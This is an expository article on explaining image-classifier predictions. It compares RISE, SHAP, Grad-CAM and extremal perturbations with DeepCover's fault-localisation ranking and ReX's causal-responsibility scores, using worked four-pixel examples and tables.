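# Explaining image classifiers with statistical fault localisation and Bayesian local surrogates, and testing whether the explanations are faithful

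## What it means to explain one prediction of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label for it, such as "goldfish" or "traffic light". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical functions whose coefficients (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. The input is a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and a common size is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. The network computes a score for every class in the training data, usually scaled to a probability, and the label is the class with the highest score. The output does not show which parts of the picture produced it.

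A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to supply that information after training, without changing the classifier. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a typical case where one is useful. ResNet50, a widely used network, labelled a photograph of several sheep "cow". Their map of important pixels placed the evidence for "cow" on a black sheep, and they suspect that the training pictures included few black sheep. Such an explanation is local, meaning that it concerns one picture and one label and does not show how the network labels cows in general.

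Methods for producing local explanations differ in how much access they need to the classifier. Gradient methods need the network's weights, because they work back from the output through the layers to compute how quickly the class score would change with each internal value or input pixel. Black-box methods only submit pictures and read the outputs. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that networks in many areas, particularly healthcare, are proprietary, and that a proprietary system may give its users only the top label. Black-box methods are more general but slower. A gradient method may need a single backward pass, while a black-box method may run the classifier hundreds or thousands of times on variations of one picture.

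### Masks, mutants and superpixels

Those variations come from masking. The method hides some pixels, runs the classifier again, and records whether the label stays the same or how far the probability falls. A copy of the picture with some pixels hidden is called a mutant, a term from software testing. The hidden pixels still need a value, called the masking value, because a network built for 50,176 pixels cannot take fewer. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) uses a background colour. Petsiuk and colleagues fade pixels to black. Other methods use the mean colour of the dataset or a blurred copy of the picture.

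None of these is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the classifier may return "balloon" if the visible region on a plain canvas happens to be oval. Blurring avoids the sharp edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so the patch isn't really hidden. Masking therefore always compares the picture with one particular substitute for it.

If each pixel is either visible or hidden, a picture of 50,176 pixels has 2^50,176 possible mutants, so any method can test only a sample of them. LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on mutants, reduces the number of possibilities by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour or texture into superpixels and masking each group as a unit. Chockler and colleagues object that LIME never refines its initial grouping, so the explanation includes irrelevant pixels when the superpixels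 are too large or too crude. Petsiuk and colleagues instead draw a coarse random grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the picture and shift it by a random amount. They also avoid masking pixels one at a time because slight changes to individual pixels can affect a network's confidence disproportionately.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published methods can be described by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to examine (such as the prediction for one input or the error over a whole dataset), and how to summarise each feature's influence. Much of the disagreement between methods results from differences in these choices.

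### Scores for pixels, or a set of pixels

Researchers use "explanation" to mean either an attribution map or a sufficient set. An attribution map gives every pixel or superpixel a number meant to indicate how much it mattered to the prediction, and software usually displays the map as a heat map over the image. A sufficient set is a set of pixels for which the classifier still gives the original label when every other pixel is replaced by the masking value. The set is minimal if removing any of its pixels changes the label. Sun and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal sufficient set, loosely following Halpern and Pearl's work on causal explanation. Chockler and colleagues report such a set covering less than 1% of a photograph of a ladybird.

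Anyone can check whether a set is sufficient by running the classifier on it once. A map is harder to check, since a pixel's score of 0.6 is defined only by the method's formula and is not in itself a claim about any run of the classifier. However, a set does not weight its pixels, and one picture may have many minimal sets. Sun and colleagues' tool DeepCover turns a map into a set by adding pixels from the top of the ranking until the classifier gives the original label again, though the set is not guaranteed to be minimal. Chockler and colleagues criticise existing methods for lacking a common definition of an explanation. For example, LIME and RISE both produce heat maps, but without such a definition the maps are not directly comparable.

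### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Researchers often conflate the two. The paper is about language systems, but the distinction applies unchanged to images.

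The standard example of a plausible explanation differing from a faithful one is a horse classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a pre-deep-learning type of classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was accurate on horses, but its heat maps for "horse" concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the classifier's decision significantly, and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". A faithful map for this classifier therefore marks the tag, even though a map marking the horse would be more plausible. The heat maps came from a method that needs the classifier's internals, but anyone with black-box access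 could repeat the cutting and pasting, which is the convincing evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a deep network on the same pictures. Its maps fell on horse and rider, and removing the tag left its decision virtually unchanged. Faithful explanations of the same label for the same photograph can therefore be quite different for different classifiers.

People can recognise a source tag, but the pixels that are enough for a confident prediction can look meaningless to them. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for minimal sets of pixels that kept networks at least 99% confident on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. The sets averaged under 5% of the image and looked like scattered dots. Four people shown 5% of the pixels named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for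 guessing. Carter and colleagues conclude that a faithful method should output these nonsensical-looking pixels, and that a method biased towards what people expect could mislead its users.

It is less clear how much these sets reveal about how a network classifies the unmasked picture. A network that can recognise an aeroplane from scattered dots does not necessarily depend on those dots when the whole aeroplane is visible. Carter and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the networks were simply overconfident on odd inputs. They trained new networks on only the 5% subsets, and these reached about the same test accuracy as networks trained on full images (92.5% for one architecture). The subsets therefore carry a real signal, but some of it may lie in the pattern of selected pixels, because a trained network selected them separately for each picture.

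For an ordinary photograph, nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. The outline of the object can't serve as one, because the classifier may have relied on something else. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road, where a map that marks the road scores worse against the car's outline even if the road really is what led the classifier to "car". Human judges can't supply the correct explanation either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model would not need the explanation. Sun and colleagues call the lack of ground truth the biggest challenge in evaluating explanations. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim that explanations of deep networks are faithful until somebody solves this problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*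 (2026), a thesis, still treats it as unsolved for language models, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and give varying results.

Banning the word is probably too strict. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it is always possible to find inputs on which it disagrees with the model. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

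Black-box methods, which only query the classifier, cannot distinguish two programs that return the same output for every picture, masked or not, but arrive at it by different steps. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that many evaluations assume that models with the same predictions share the same reasoning. A black-box explanation can be faithful only to how the classifier's outputs respond to changes in the input.

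### Four methods for comparison

Four methods serve again and again as the yardsticks for newer ones.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is a gradient method. It starts with the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, which are grids that record where in the picture each learned pattern occurs. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. This takes little compute but gives a coarse result, a 14 by 14 grid for some common networks, which software then stretches over the picture.

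*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which scores features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The features are the players and the model's output is the payout. A feature's score is the change in output when it joins the features already present, averaged over every order in which the features could join. Lundberg and Lee prove that only these scores meet three conditions together: they add up to the output, they are zero for absent features, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution. Their black-box version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the scores by weighted linear regression on masked inputs.

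RISE needs only the classifier's outputs on randomly masked copies of the image. A pixel's score is the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) introduces extremal perturbations. For a given area, say 10% of the picture, the method searches for the smoothly shaped region of that size that gives the highest class score when everything outside it is blurred. It repeats the search for other areas and reports the smallest region that reaches a chosen score. The search uses the network's gradients, so the method is not black-box, even though it works by masking the picture.

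### A classifier with four pixels

The differences are easiest to see on a classifier small enough to write down. Its input is a picture with four pixels, a, b, c and d, and it returns the label y exactly when a is visible and at least one of b and c is visible. Pixel d is irrelevant. Of the 16 possible masks, six keep the label and ten lose it.

| Number of visible pixels | Visible pixels, label kept | Visible pixels, label lost |
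|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | none |
| 1 | – | a; b; c; d |
| 2 | ab; ac | ad; bc; bd; cd |
| 3 | abc; abd; acd | bcd |
| 4 | abcd | – |

Here the output is 1 when the label is y and 0 otherwise, and all masks are equally likely. RISE gives pixel a a score of 0.75, because six of the eight masks that leave it visible keep the label. For pixel b, four of eight masks keep the label, so b scores 0.5, and by symmetry so does c. Pixel d scores 0.375, or three out of eight.

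Suppose the pixels appear one at a time in random order. Exactly one of them turns the output from 0 to 1, and each pixel's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which it is that pixel. Pixel a changes the output if b or c has appeared before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders. Pixel b changes it only if a has already appeared and c has not, which happens in one sixth of the orders. By symmetry, c also has a value of one sixth, and d has a value of zero because it never changes the output.

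| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE score | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Minimal sufficient sets that include it | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The minimal sufficient sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. Each covers half the picture, and leaving aside blur and smoothness, either is the smallest region in the sense of Fong and colleagues. They also describe a deletion version of their method, which looks for a region whose removal suppresses the score. The smallest such region here is {a}.

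RISE gives an irrelevant pixel a score of 0.375 because six of the 16 masks keep the label. A pixel that makes no difference gets this average, so only a score's distance from the average is informative. Somebody who takes zero on a RISE map to mean "irrelevant" will misread it, even if the scores are computed accurately. The scores also depend on how the masks are drawn. If every pixel were visible with probability 0.8 instead of one half, the same formula would give 0.96, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.768.

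Such differences are large on real models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two differing explanations is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because each method defines importance differently. The four-pixel case is consistent with this. We know the whole mechanism and every number in the table is right, but the numbers differ because the average output with a pixel visible, a pixel's fair share of the output and the pixels that would suffice are different quantities. An explanation can still be wrong, however, and a map that ranked d highest would be wrong under every one of these definitions.

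## Ranking pixels with fault-localisation formulas: DeepCover

DeepCover provides both kinds of explanation, a score for every pixel and a sufficient set. It scores the pixels with formulas that programmers use to find the faulty part of a program, then builds the set from the highest-scoring pixels.

### Fault localisation in programs

Programmers test a program by running it on inputs whose correct outputs are known. A test fails if the program returns a different output, which shows that the program contains a fault but not where the fault is. Statistical fault localisation narrows the search by recording which parts of the program ran during each test, along with whether the test passed. As Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016) describe in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, a fault localisation technique takes a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails,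 and returns a list of program parts, such as lines or statements, ranked from most to least suspicious. The programmer then reads the code in that order.

The calculation needs four counts for each program part:

- ef: the number of failing tests that executed the part
- ep: the number of passing tests that executed it
- nf: the number of failing tests that did not execute it
- np: the number of passing tests that did not execute it

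A formula turns these counts into a suspiciousness score. The literature contains more than a hundred such formulas, and DeepCover includes four of the best known.

| Formula | Suspiciousness score |
|---|---|
| Ochiai | ef / √((ef + nf) × (ef + ep)) |
| Tarantula | (ef / (ef + nf)) / (ef / (ef + nf) + ep / (ep + np)) |
| Zoltar | ef / (ef + nf + ep + 10,000 × nf × ep / ef) |
| Wong-II | ef − ep |

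The Ochiai score is the square root of the product of two fractions. The first is the share of failing tests that executed the part, and the second is the failure rate among the tests that executed it. The score is therefore high only if both fractions are high. The formula comes from zoology, and Sun and colleagues cite a 1957 study of the distribution of soleoid fishes around Japan as its source.

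Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that executed a part of the program with the share of passing tests that did. A part that runs in equal shares of both groups scores 0.5, and a part that runs only in failing tests scores 1. Because the formula uses shares, it still works when passing tests greatly outnumber failing ones.

Zoltar divides ef by the number of tests that failed, executed the part, or both. It adds a very large penalty to the denominator if some failing test skipped the part and some passing test executed it. The penalty makes sense for a program with a single fault, because such a program can fail only when the faulty part runs, so a part that a failing test skipped is not the fault. Wong-II subtracts the number of passing tests that executed the part from ef.

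A small program is meant to return the absolute value of a number. It should flip the sign of a negative number, but the programmer has written "add 10" by mistake. The program returns any other number unchanged. Of the tests −5, −2, −1, 0, 3 and 5, only −2 and −1 fail, with outputs of 8 and 9. The test with −5 passes because adding 10 happens to give the right answer.

| Program part | ef | ep | nf | np | Ochiai | Tarantula | Zoltar | Wong-II |
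|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the number | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −2 |
| Add 10 to a negative number (the fault) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Return any other number unchanged | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

All four formulas put the faulty part first, even though one passing test executed it. (Zoltar's formula divides by zero for the last part, and the table sets the score to zero.)

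### From program parts to pixels

Sun, Chockler and colleagues first described the method in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2019), where they called the tool Protozoa and compared it only with SHAP. Sun and colleagues presented the fuller version, DeepCover, at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020.

DeepCover treats pixels as program parts and mutants as tests. Programmers use fault localisation to find out why a program went wrong, but DeepCover uses it to explain a label, whether or not the label is correct.

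DeepCover looks for a minimal sufficient set of pixels as its explanation. Halpern and Pearl also require that an explanation is not obvious, meaning that the user could have imagined a different one beforehand, but Sun and colleagues argue that nearly every picture meets this condition. Their definition fixes the masking value at the background colour, so a set that is sufficient on a black background may fail on a grey one. Finding an exact minimal set is intractable for pictures of ordinary size, so DeepCover approximates one by generating mutants, ranking the pixels, and adding pixels to a blank picture in order of rank.

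### Generating the mutants

The generator adjusts one quantity, the fraction of pixels to mask. In each round, DeepCover masks that fraction of the pixels at random, runs the classifier, and stores the mutant along with whether it kept the label. The fraction then goes up by a fixed step if the mutant kept the label, and down by the same step if it didn't. Sun and colleagues start at 1/5, use a step of 1/6 and stop at 2,000 mutants. They chose these values by trial and error, kept them for all experiments, and acknowledge that the values may be overfitted. For a picture of 50,176 pixels, the first mutant hides about 10,035 pixels, and each step adds or removes about 8,363.

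The procedure is meant to produce about as many label-keeping mutants as label-losing ones, because a rule of thumb in debugging is to balance passing and failing tests. Each label-keeping mutant raises the fraction by one step, and each label-losing mutant lowers it by one step. The range from 0 to 1 is only six steps wide, so the two totals can't differ by more than about five, even after 2,000 rounds. The balance fails if the classifier gives the original label even to a completely masked picture, because the fraction then stays at 1 and every further mutant is the same blank picture.

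Adjusting the fraction of masked pixels raises the scores of irrelevant pixels. Mutants with fewer masked pixels are more likely to keep the label, so even an irrelevant pixel is visible more often in label-keeping mutants than in label-losing ones. Suppose a classifier always keeps the label with 37% of the pixels masked and always loses it with 53% masked. The generator will soon alternate between these two fractions, and a pixel with no influence on the classifier will be visible in about 63% of the label-keeping mutants and 47% of the label-losing ones. The effect is the same for all irrelevant pixels, so it does not change the ranking, but there is no fixed score that identifies a pixel as irrelevant. RISE maps have the same limitation.

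Two thousand mutants are also a small sample for 50,176 pixels. With 1,000 mutants in each group, the difference between a pixel's visibility in the two groups has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If every pixel were irrelevant, about 1,100 of them would still be more than two standard errors above the average by chance. Few single pixels in a photograph have enough influence to stand out from this noise. Yet Sun and colleagues report that reducing the number of mutants from 2,000 to 200, which makes the standard errors about three times as large, enlarged the explanations by an average of only 3% of the picture's pixels. This is surprising if the tool masks pixels independently, as the printed algorithm does, but less so if the implementation masks them in patches, because neighbouring pixels would then share evidence.

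### Which mutants count as failing

For each pixel, Sun and colleagues count the passing and failing mutants in which it is visible and those in which it is masked, which gives four counts. A mutant passes if it keeps the label and fails otherwise, which they describe as "slightly abusing the notions of passing and failing tests". A visible pixel is treated as executed and a masked one as not executed.

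The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows that this definition cannot be right as printed. The classifier returns the label exactly when pixel a and at least one of b and c are visible, and pixel d has no effect. DeepCover would sample masks, but four pixels have only 16 possible masks, so this example can use them all. Six keep the label and ten lose it.

| Count, as printed | a | b | c | d |
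|---|---|---|---|---|
| ef (label lost, pixel visible) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| ep (label kept, pixel visible) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| nf (label lost, pixel masked) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| np (label kept, pixel masked) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ochiai scores pixel a at 2 / √(10 × 8), or 0.22, pixels b and c at 0.45, and pixel d at 0.56. The irrelevant pixel, d, ranks highest, and a, the only pixel that the classifier cannot do without, ranks lowest. The formula works as intended, since it gives high scores to parts associated with failure. If failure means losing the label, those parts are the visible pixels that do least to preserve it.

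Either of two changes repairs the ranking. The first counts a mutant as failing when it keeps the label, which fits the aim of explaining why the label occurred. Pixel a then scores 6 / √(6 × 8), or 0.87, b and c each score 0.58, and d scores 0.43. The second keeps the original definition of "failing" but counts a pixel as executed when it is masked, so that masking is the suspected cause of losing the label. Pixels a, b, c and d then score 0.89, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.56. The other formulas behave in the same way. Each cell in the table below gives the score of a, then the score shared by b and c, then the score of d.

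| Formula | As printed | "Failing" means label kept | "Executed" means masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 0.22; 0.45; 0.56 | 0.87; 0.58; 0.43 | 0.89; 0.67; 0.56 |
| Tarantula | 0.17; 0.38; 0.50 | 0.83; 0.63; 0.50 | 1.00; 0.64; 0.50 |
| Zoltar | 0.00001; 0.00007; 0.00017 | 0.75; 0.00020; 0.00006 | 0.80; 0.00045; 0.00017 |
| Wong-II | −4; 0; 2 | 4; 0; −2 | 8; 4; 2 |

The 2019 paper prints the same definition, and both papers repeat, when describing the generator, that mutants that keep the label count as passing tests, so the error is not limited to one line. But the tool itself is very unlikely to work this way. Sun and colleagues report that for nearly 40% of test pictures, DeepCover found a sufficient set of no more than 10% of the pixels. A reversed ranking could hardly do that, because it would add the useful pixels last. Only DeepCover's source code can show which of the two repairs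 the tool uses, if either. Anyone who reimplements DeepCover from the text should first run it on a classifier as simple as this one.

### Adding pixels until the label returns

After ranking the pixels, DeepCover starts from a fully masked image and uncovers them one at a time, highest score first. It runs the classifier after each pixel and stops as soon as the original label returns, and the pixels uncovered by then are the explanation.

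When "failing" means that the label is kept, DeepCover starts on the four-pixel classifier by uncovering a, which is not enough to get the label. It then uncovers b as well, gets the label, and returns {a, b}. Since b and c have the same score, it could also return {a, c}. With the counts as printed, it would uncover d, b and c without getting the label, then uncover a and return the whole picture.

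The resulting set of pixels is always sufficient, because the classifier has just given the label on exactly that set. The procedure must end, because uncovering every pixel restores the original picture. Sun and colleagues point out that the running time grows only in proportion to the number of mutants and the size of the picture. The running time is still considerable if the tool runs the classifier after uncovering each pixel, as in the printed algorithm. An explanation covering 10% of a 224 by 224 picture then takes about 5,018 runs, more than twice the number of mutants (2,000).

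However, the set need not be minimal, because DeepCover never goes back to remove a pixel that later ones have made unnecessary. Suppose a different four-pixel classifier returns the label when a and b are both visible, or when c and d are both visible. The four pixels play identical roles, so with all 16 masks every formula gives them the same score and the order is arbitrary. If the order is a, c, b, d, DeepCover stops with {a, b, c}, although {a, b} is enough. The procedure returns a minimal set only if the second pixel is the partner of the first, which is the case in a third of all orders.

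Sun and colleagues believe that such redundancy is usually small, because higher-ranked pixels have a larger effect on the classifier's decision. The example above casts some doubt on this, since pixel c has as large an effect as any other pixel. It is superfluous only because it belongs to a different sufficient set from the one DeepCover completed. Redundancy is probably greatest in pictures that contain several good pieces of evidence for the label, such as two dogs or a dog's face and its body. It arises because DeepCover scores each pixel separately and so does not record which pixels work together. A second pass could mask each uncovered pixel again and leave it masked if the label stayed the same. This would remove c but require one more run per pixel.

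They also defend redundancy, citing research in which people preferred explanations that contain some. That may be a good reason to show users a slightly larger set, but it concerns plausibility and does not help somebody who wants to know which pixels the classifier does not need. The same is true of their remark that listing all the explanations of a picture would not necessarily give more insight. In the example, a user who sees only {a, b} does not learn that the classifier would give the same label with both pixels masked.

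### How the ranking differs from RISE

Sun and colleagues name two differences between DeepCover and RISE. RISE averages the classifier's confidence, while DeepCover records only whether the label stayed the same. RISE scores each pixel using only the mutants in which it is visible, while DeepCover also uses those in which it is masked.

The use of masked cases matters less than it appears to, because all pixels share the same set of mutants. The totals of label-keeping and label-losing mutants are therefore the same for every pixel, and subtracting the counts that leave a pixel visible gives the two masked counts. Wong-II does not use the masked counts. Tarantula uses them only to compute the two totals, and its ranking of pixels depends only on the ratio of ef to ep. If "failing" means that the label is kept, this ranking is the same as ranking pixels by the share of label-keeping mutants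 among those that leave the pixel visible. That share is the RISE score of a classifier whose only outputs are 0 and 1. In the four-pixel example, where every pixel is visible in eight masks, Ochiai's repaired scores are also the RISE scores (0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.375) multiplied by 1.15.

A more substantial difference is that DeepCover uses labels instead of confidences, so it can explain a system that returns only its top label. However, this loses information. A mutant that lowers the probability of "goldfish" from 0.95 to 0.35 is treated the same as one that leaves it unchanged, provided that "goldfish" is still the most probable class. This loss of information is also why DeepCover needs the balancing step. If 99% of the mutants lose the label, the labels alone contain very little information about which pixels matter, while small differences in confidence may still be informative.

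Sun and colleagues also claim that DeepCover, unlike RISE, does not depend on a particular way of sampling masks so long as the mutants are balanced. But DeepCover can rank an irrelevant pixel first even when they are balanced. For the first four-pixel classifier, a balanced set could contain three mutants that keep the label, with abd, acd and abcd visible, and three that lose it, with only a, only b and only c visible. The irrelevant pixel d is visible in every mutant that keeps the label and in none that lose it. If "failing" means that the label is kept, Ochiai gives d the maximum score of 1 and a only 0.87. A large random sample is very unlikely to be this lopsided, so the method can work, but it relies on random masking and enough mutants as much as on balance.

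In Sun and colleagues' experiments, DeepCover produced smaller sufficient sets than RISE, and its sets grew less when there were fewer mutants. Because the two tools' formulas are so similar, the difference probably comes more from how they draw their masks, or from the use of labels, than from the arithmetic of fault localisation. Sun and colleagues did not test these factors separately.

### A cowboy hat explained by a face

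Sun and colleagues applied DeepCover to Xception, a network that classifies photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. Xception correctly labelled a photograph of a person in a cowboy hat as "cowboy hat", but DeepCover's explanation consisted of the face and not the hat. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network did not base its decision on the correct feature and that the explanation reveals a flaw in its reasoning.

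Part of this conclusion is secure. DeepCover stops only when the classifier gives the original label to the uncovered pixels, so Xception did label an image "cowboy hat" when it showed little more than a face on a plain background. This is a defect in Xception, and it may have arisen because people are usually wearing the cowboy hats in the training photographs.

A sufficient set that leaves out the hat does not prove that the network ignored it, because pixels outside the set can still affect the classification. In the first four-pixel example, {a, b} is sufficient, but the classifier also responds to c, which can take the place of b. The hat alone might also be enough for the label "cowboy hat". Running the classifier with the face masked and the hat visible would have tested this, but Sun and colleagues report no such run. The photograph is therefore good evidence that Xception associates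 faces with cowboy hats, but weaker evidence that the hat made no difference to this prediction.

### How much of debugging carries over

Fault localisation needs only counts and no knowledge of how the program works inside. This is its main practical advantage, and it applies equally to the network.

DeepCover has one advantage over a debugger because it chooses at random which pixels to mask. Among masks of the same size, an association between a pixel being visible and the label is therefore evidence, apart from sampling noise, that the pixel affects the label rather than just accompanying other pixels that do. In ordinary testing, the input determines which statements run, and statements in the same block always run together, so a harmless statement in the fault's block looks as suspicious as the fault.

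The theoretical guarantees carry over less well. Sun and colleagues refer to "single-bug optimal" formulas, which are certain to locate a fault when it is the only cause of the program's failure. These guarantees rely on every failing test having executed the only fault, as Zoltar's penalty illustrates. If "failing" means that the label is kept, the equivalent for an image is a pixel that is visible in every label-keeping mutant. Pixel a in the first example is one, so Zoltar gives it a score of 0.75, while no other pixel gets more than 0.0002. The second example has no such pixel because it has two interchangeable pairs. Photographs rarely have one either, because a network seldom needs any one particular pixel. Sun and colleagues accept that a single best feature is not always available and add that single-bug optimal formulas often do well on programs with several faults. This empirical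 observation would need separate confirmation for images. In the 2019 paper they were more cautious, writing that formulas that work well for software may be inadequate for neural networks because they rest on statistical correlation.

Even for programs, assuming a single faulty statement is mostly a convenience. Pearson and colleagues cite a finding that 76% of real bug fixes span several statements. In 30% of cases the fix only adds new code, so no existing statement is wrong. An image's label can also depend on something being absent. A network might answer "plate" only if there is no food on the plate, and no ranking of the pixels in the picture could identify the missing food.

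Pearson and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice among the four formulas matters little. They checked ten published claims that one fault-localisation technique is better than another. On 3,242 artificial faults, which tools had inserted into six real programs, their results agreed with seven of the claims. On 323 real faults from the same programs, their results either contradicted each claim or showed no significant difference, and Ochiai and Tarantula performed about equally well. When they systematically varied the other design choices too, the formula was one of the least important. If images resemble programs in this respect, the design of the masks deserves more attention than the choice of formula. Sun and colleagues recommend using several formulas together, but they give no rule for combining the rankings. The difference between the results on artificial and real faults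 is also a reason for caution about image benchmarks with planted answers, such as the one Sun and colleagues built by pasting parts of a red panda into other pictures.

In debugging, a programmer who suspects a statement can correct it and see whether the tests pass, and researchers can compare a ranking with the repair that the developers actually made. Image classification offers no such check, because a correct label on an ordinary photograph has no repair. DeepCover's developers soon looked beyond fault localisation. In *Explanations for Occluded Images*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) added a method based on causal theory to the tool because they found that existing algorithms did poorly when something partly covered the object. Chockler and colleagues later criticised existing tools for lacking formal definitions, which by implication included the fault-localisation version of DeepCover.

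## From fault scores to causal responsibility: ReX

Partly covered objects led Chockler and colleagues to causal theory in 2021. Such objects are unusual in ImageNet, where photographs generally show the object clearly and the pixels that explain the label tend to form one connected region. A person walking in front of a bus splits that region in two. In *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) added obstructions to ImageNet photographs and found that DeepCover's explanations were smaller than RISE's but covered much more of the obstructions.

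The new scores come from the theory of actual causality, which defines when one particular event caused another. The group first released the method as a separate tool, then added it to DeepCover, and has since developed it into ReX, the subject of the 2026 paper. ReX differs from DeepCover only in how it ranks pixels. Both build an explanation by uncovering pixels in order of rank until the label returns.

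### Causes and degrees of responsibility

The simplest test of whether one event caused another is to ask whether the second would have happened without the first. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) repeats a well-known case in which this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, the bottle would still have shattered, because Billy's rock would have hit it. Halpern and Pearl's theory changes the test by holding other facts fixed. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if that stays fixed while Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause.

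Responsibility measures how close an event came to being decisive. If k other things must change before the outcome depends on the event, its responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Suppose three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Two of them would have to abstain before the third vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/3. If only one person had voted, that person's responsibility would be 1.

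In 2021 Chockler and colleagues applied this directly to pixels. A pixel is a cause of the label if there is a set of other pixels, called a witness, such that masking all or part of the witness keeps the label, but masking the whole witness together with the pixel changes the label. The number k is the size of the smallest witness.

The four-pixel classifier from the earlier sections returns its label when pixel a and at least one of b and c are visible. Masking a alone loses the label, so a has responsibility 1. Pixels b and c each become decisive only after the other is masked, so each has responsibility 1/2. Pixel d is never decisive, so it has responsibility 0. This is an improvement on RISE and the fault-localisation formulas, at least for exact scores, because neither gives irrelevant pixels a fixed score that identifies them as irrelevant.

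### From the full picture to the blank one

In their 2026 paper, Chockler and colleagues change the definition and describe the classifier by a causal model with two layers. The first layer has one variable per pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. The second layer is a single output variable, which is 1 if the classifier gives the masked picture the original label and 0 otherwise. The step from the first layer to the second includes everything that happens inside the network, so the causal model requires no access to weights or gradients.

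A single-context explanation is a minimal sufficient set of pixels, meaning that no proper subset of it is sufficient. The "single context" is the blank picture from which the definition starts. A pixel's sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation contains it.

The explanations of the four-pixel classifier are {a, b} and {a, c}, so a, b and c each have a sufficient responsibility of 1/2 and d has 0. Pixel a no longer scores higher than b and c because the starting point has changed. The 2021 definition starts from the full picture and masks pixels, and masking a alone changes the classification. The 2026 definition starts from a blank picture and uncovers pixels, so a, like b and c, is sufficient only in combination with another pixel.

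Chockler and colleagues make the change explicit in an appendix to the 2026 paper. They prove that, provided the blank picture has some other label, a set is a single-context explanation exactly when masking that set is an actual cause of the blank picture not having the label. Strictly, then, the theory of causality explains why the blank picture lacks the label, but doesn't directly explain why the photograph has it.

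Each definition has its advantages. If a classifier returns a label when any one of three pixels is visible, the 2021 definition gives each pixel 1/3, like the voters, and the score falls further with every additional pixel that would be enough on its own. Photographs often contain a lot of redundant evidence, so useful pixels could get tiny scores. The 2026 definition avoids this by giving each of the three pixels a score of 1, but it also ties a, b and c in the four-pixel example. If ReX uncovers b and c before a, as it does in a third of the possible orders, it returns {a, b, c}, which contains a superfluous pixel. The 2021 scores always put a first, so the extraction stops at a minimal pair.

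### What the printed algorithm computes

As written, the pseudocode for computing responsibility follows neither definition. For a given part of the picture, it considers all mutants that keep the label and leave that part visible, and sets k to the smallest number of masked parts among them. The accompanying text also requires that masking the given part as well changes the label, but the formula omits this condition. The results also depend on whether the unmasked picture counts as a mutant.

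| How responsibility is computed | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 definition | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2026 definition | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Formula, unmasked picture included | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Formula, unmasked picture excluded | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Prose, unmasked picture included | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Prose, unmasked picture excluded | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

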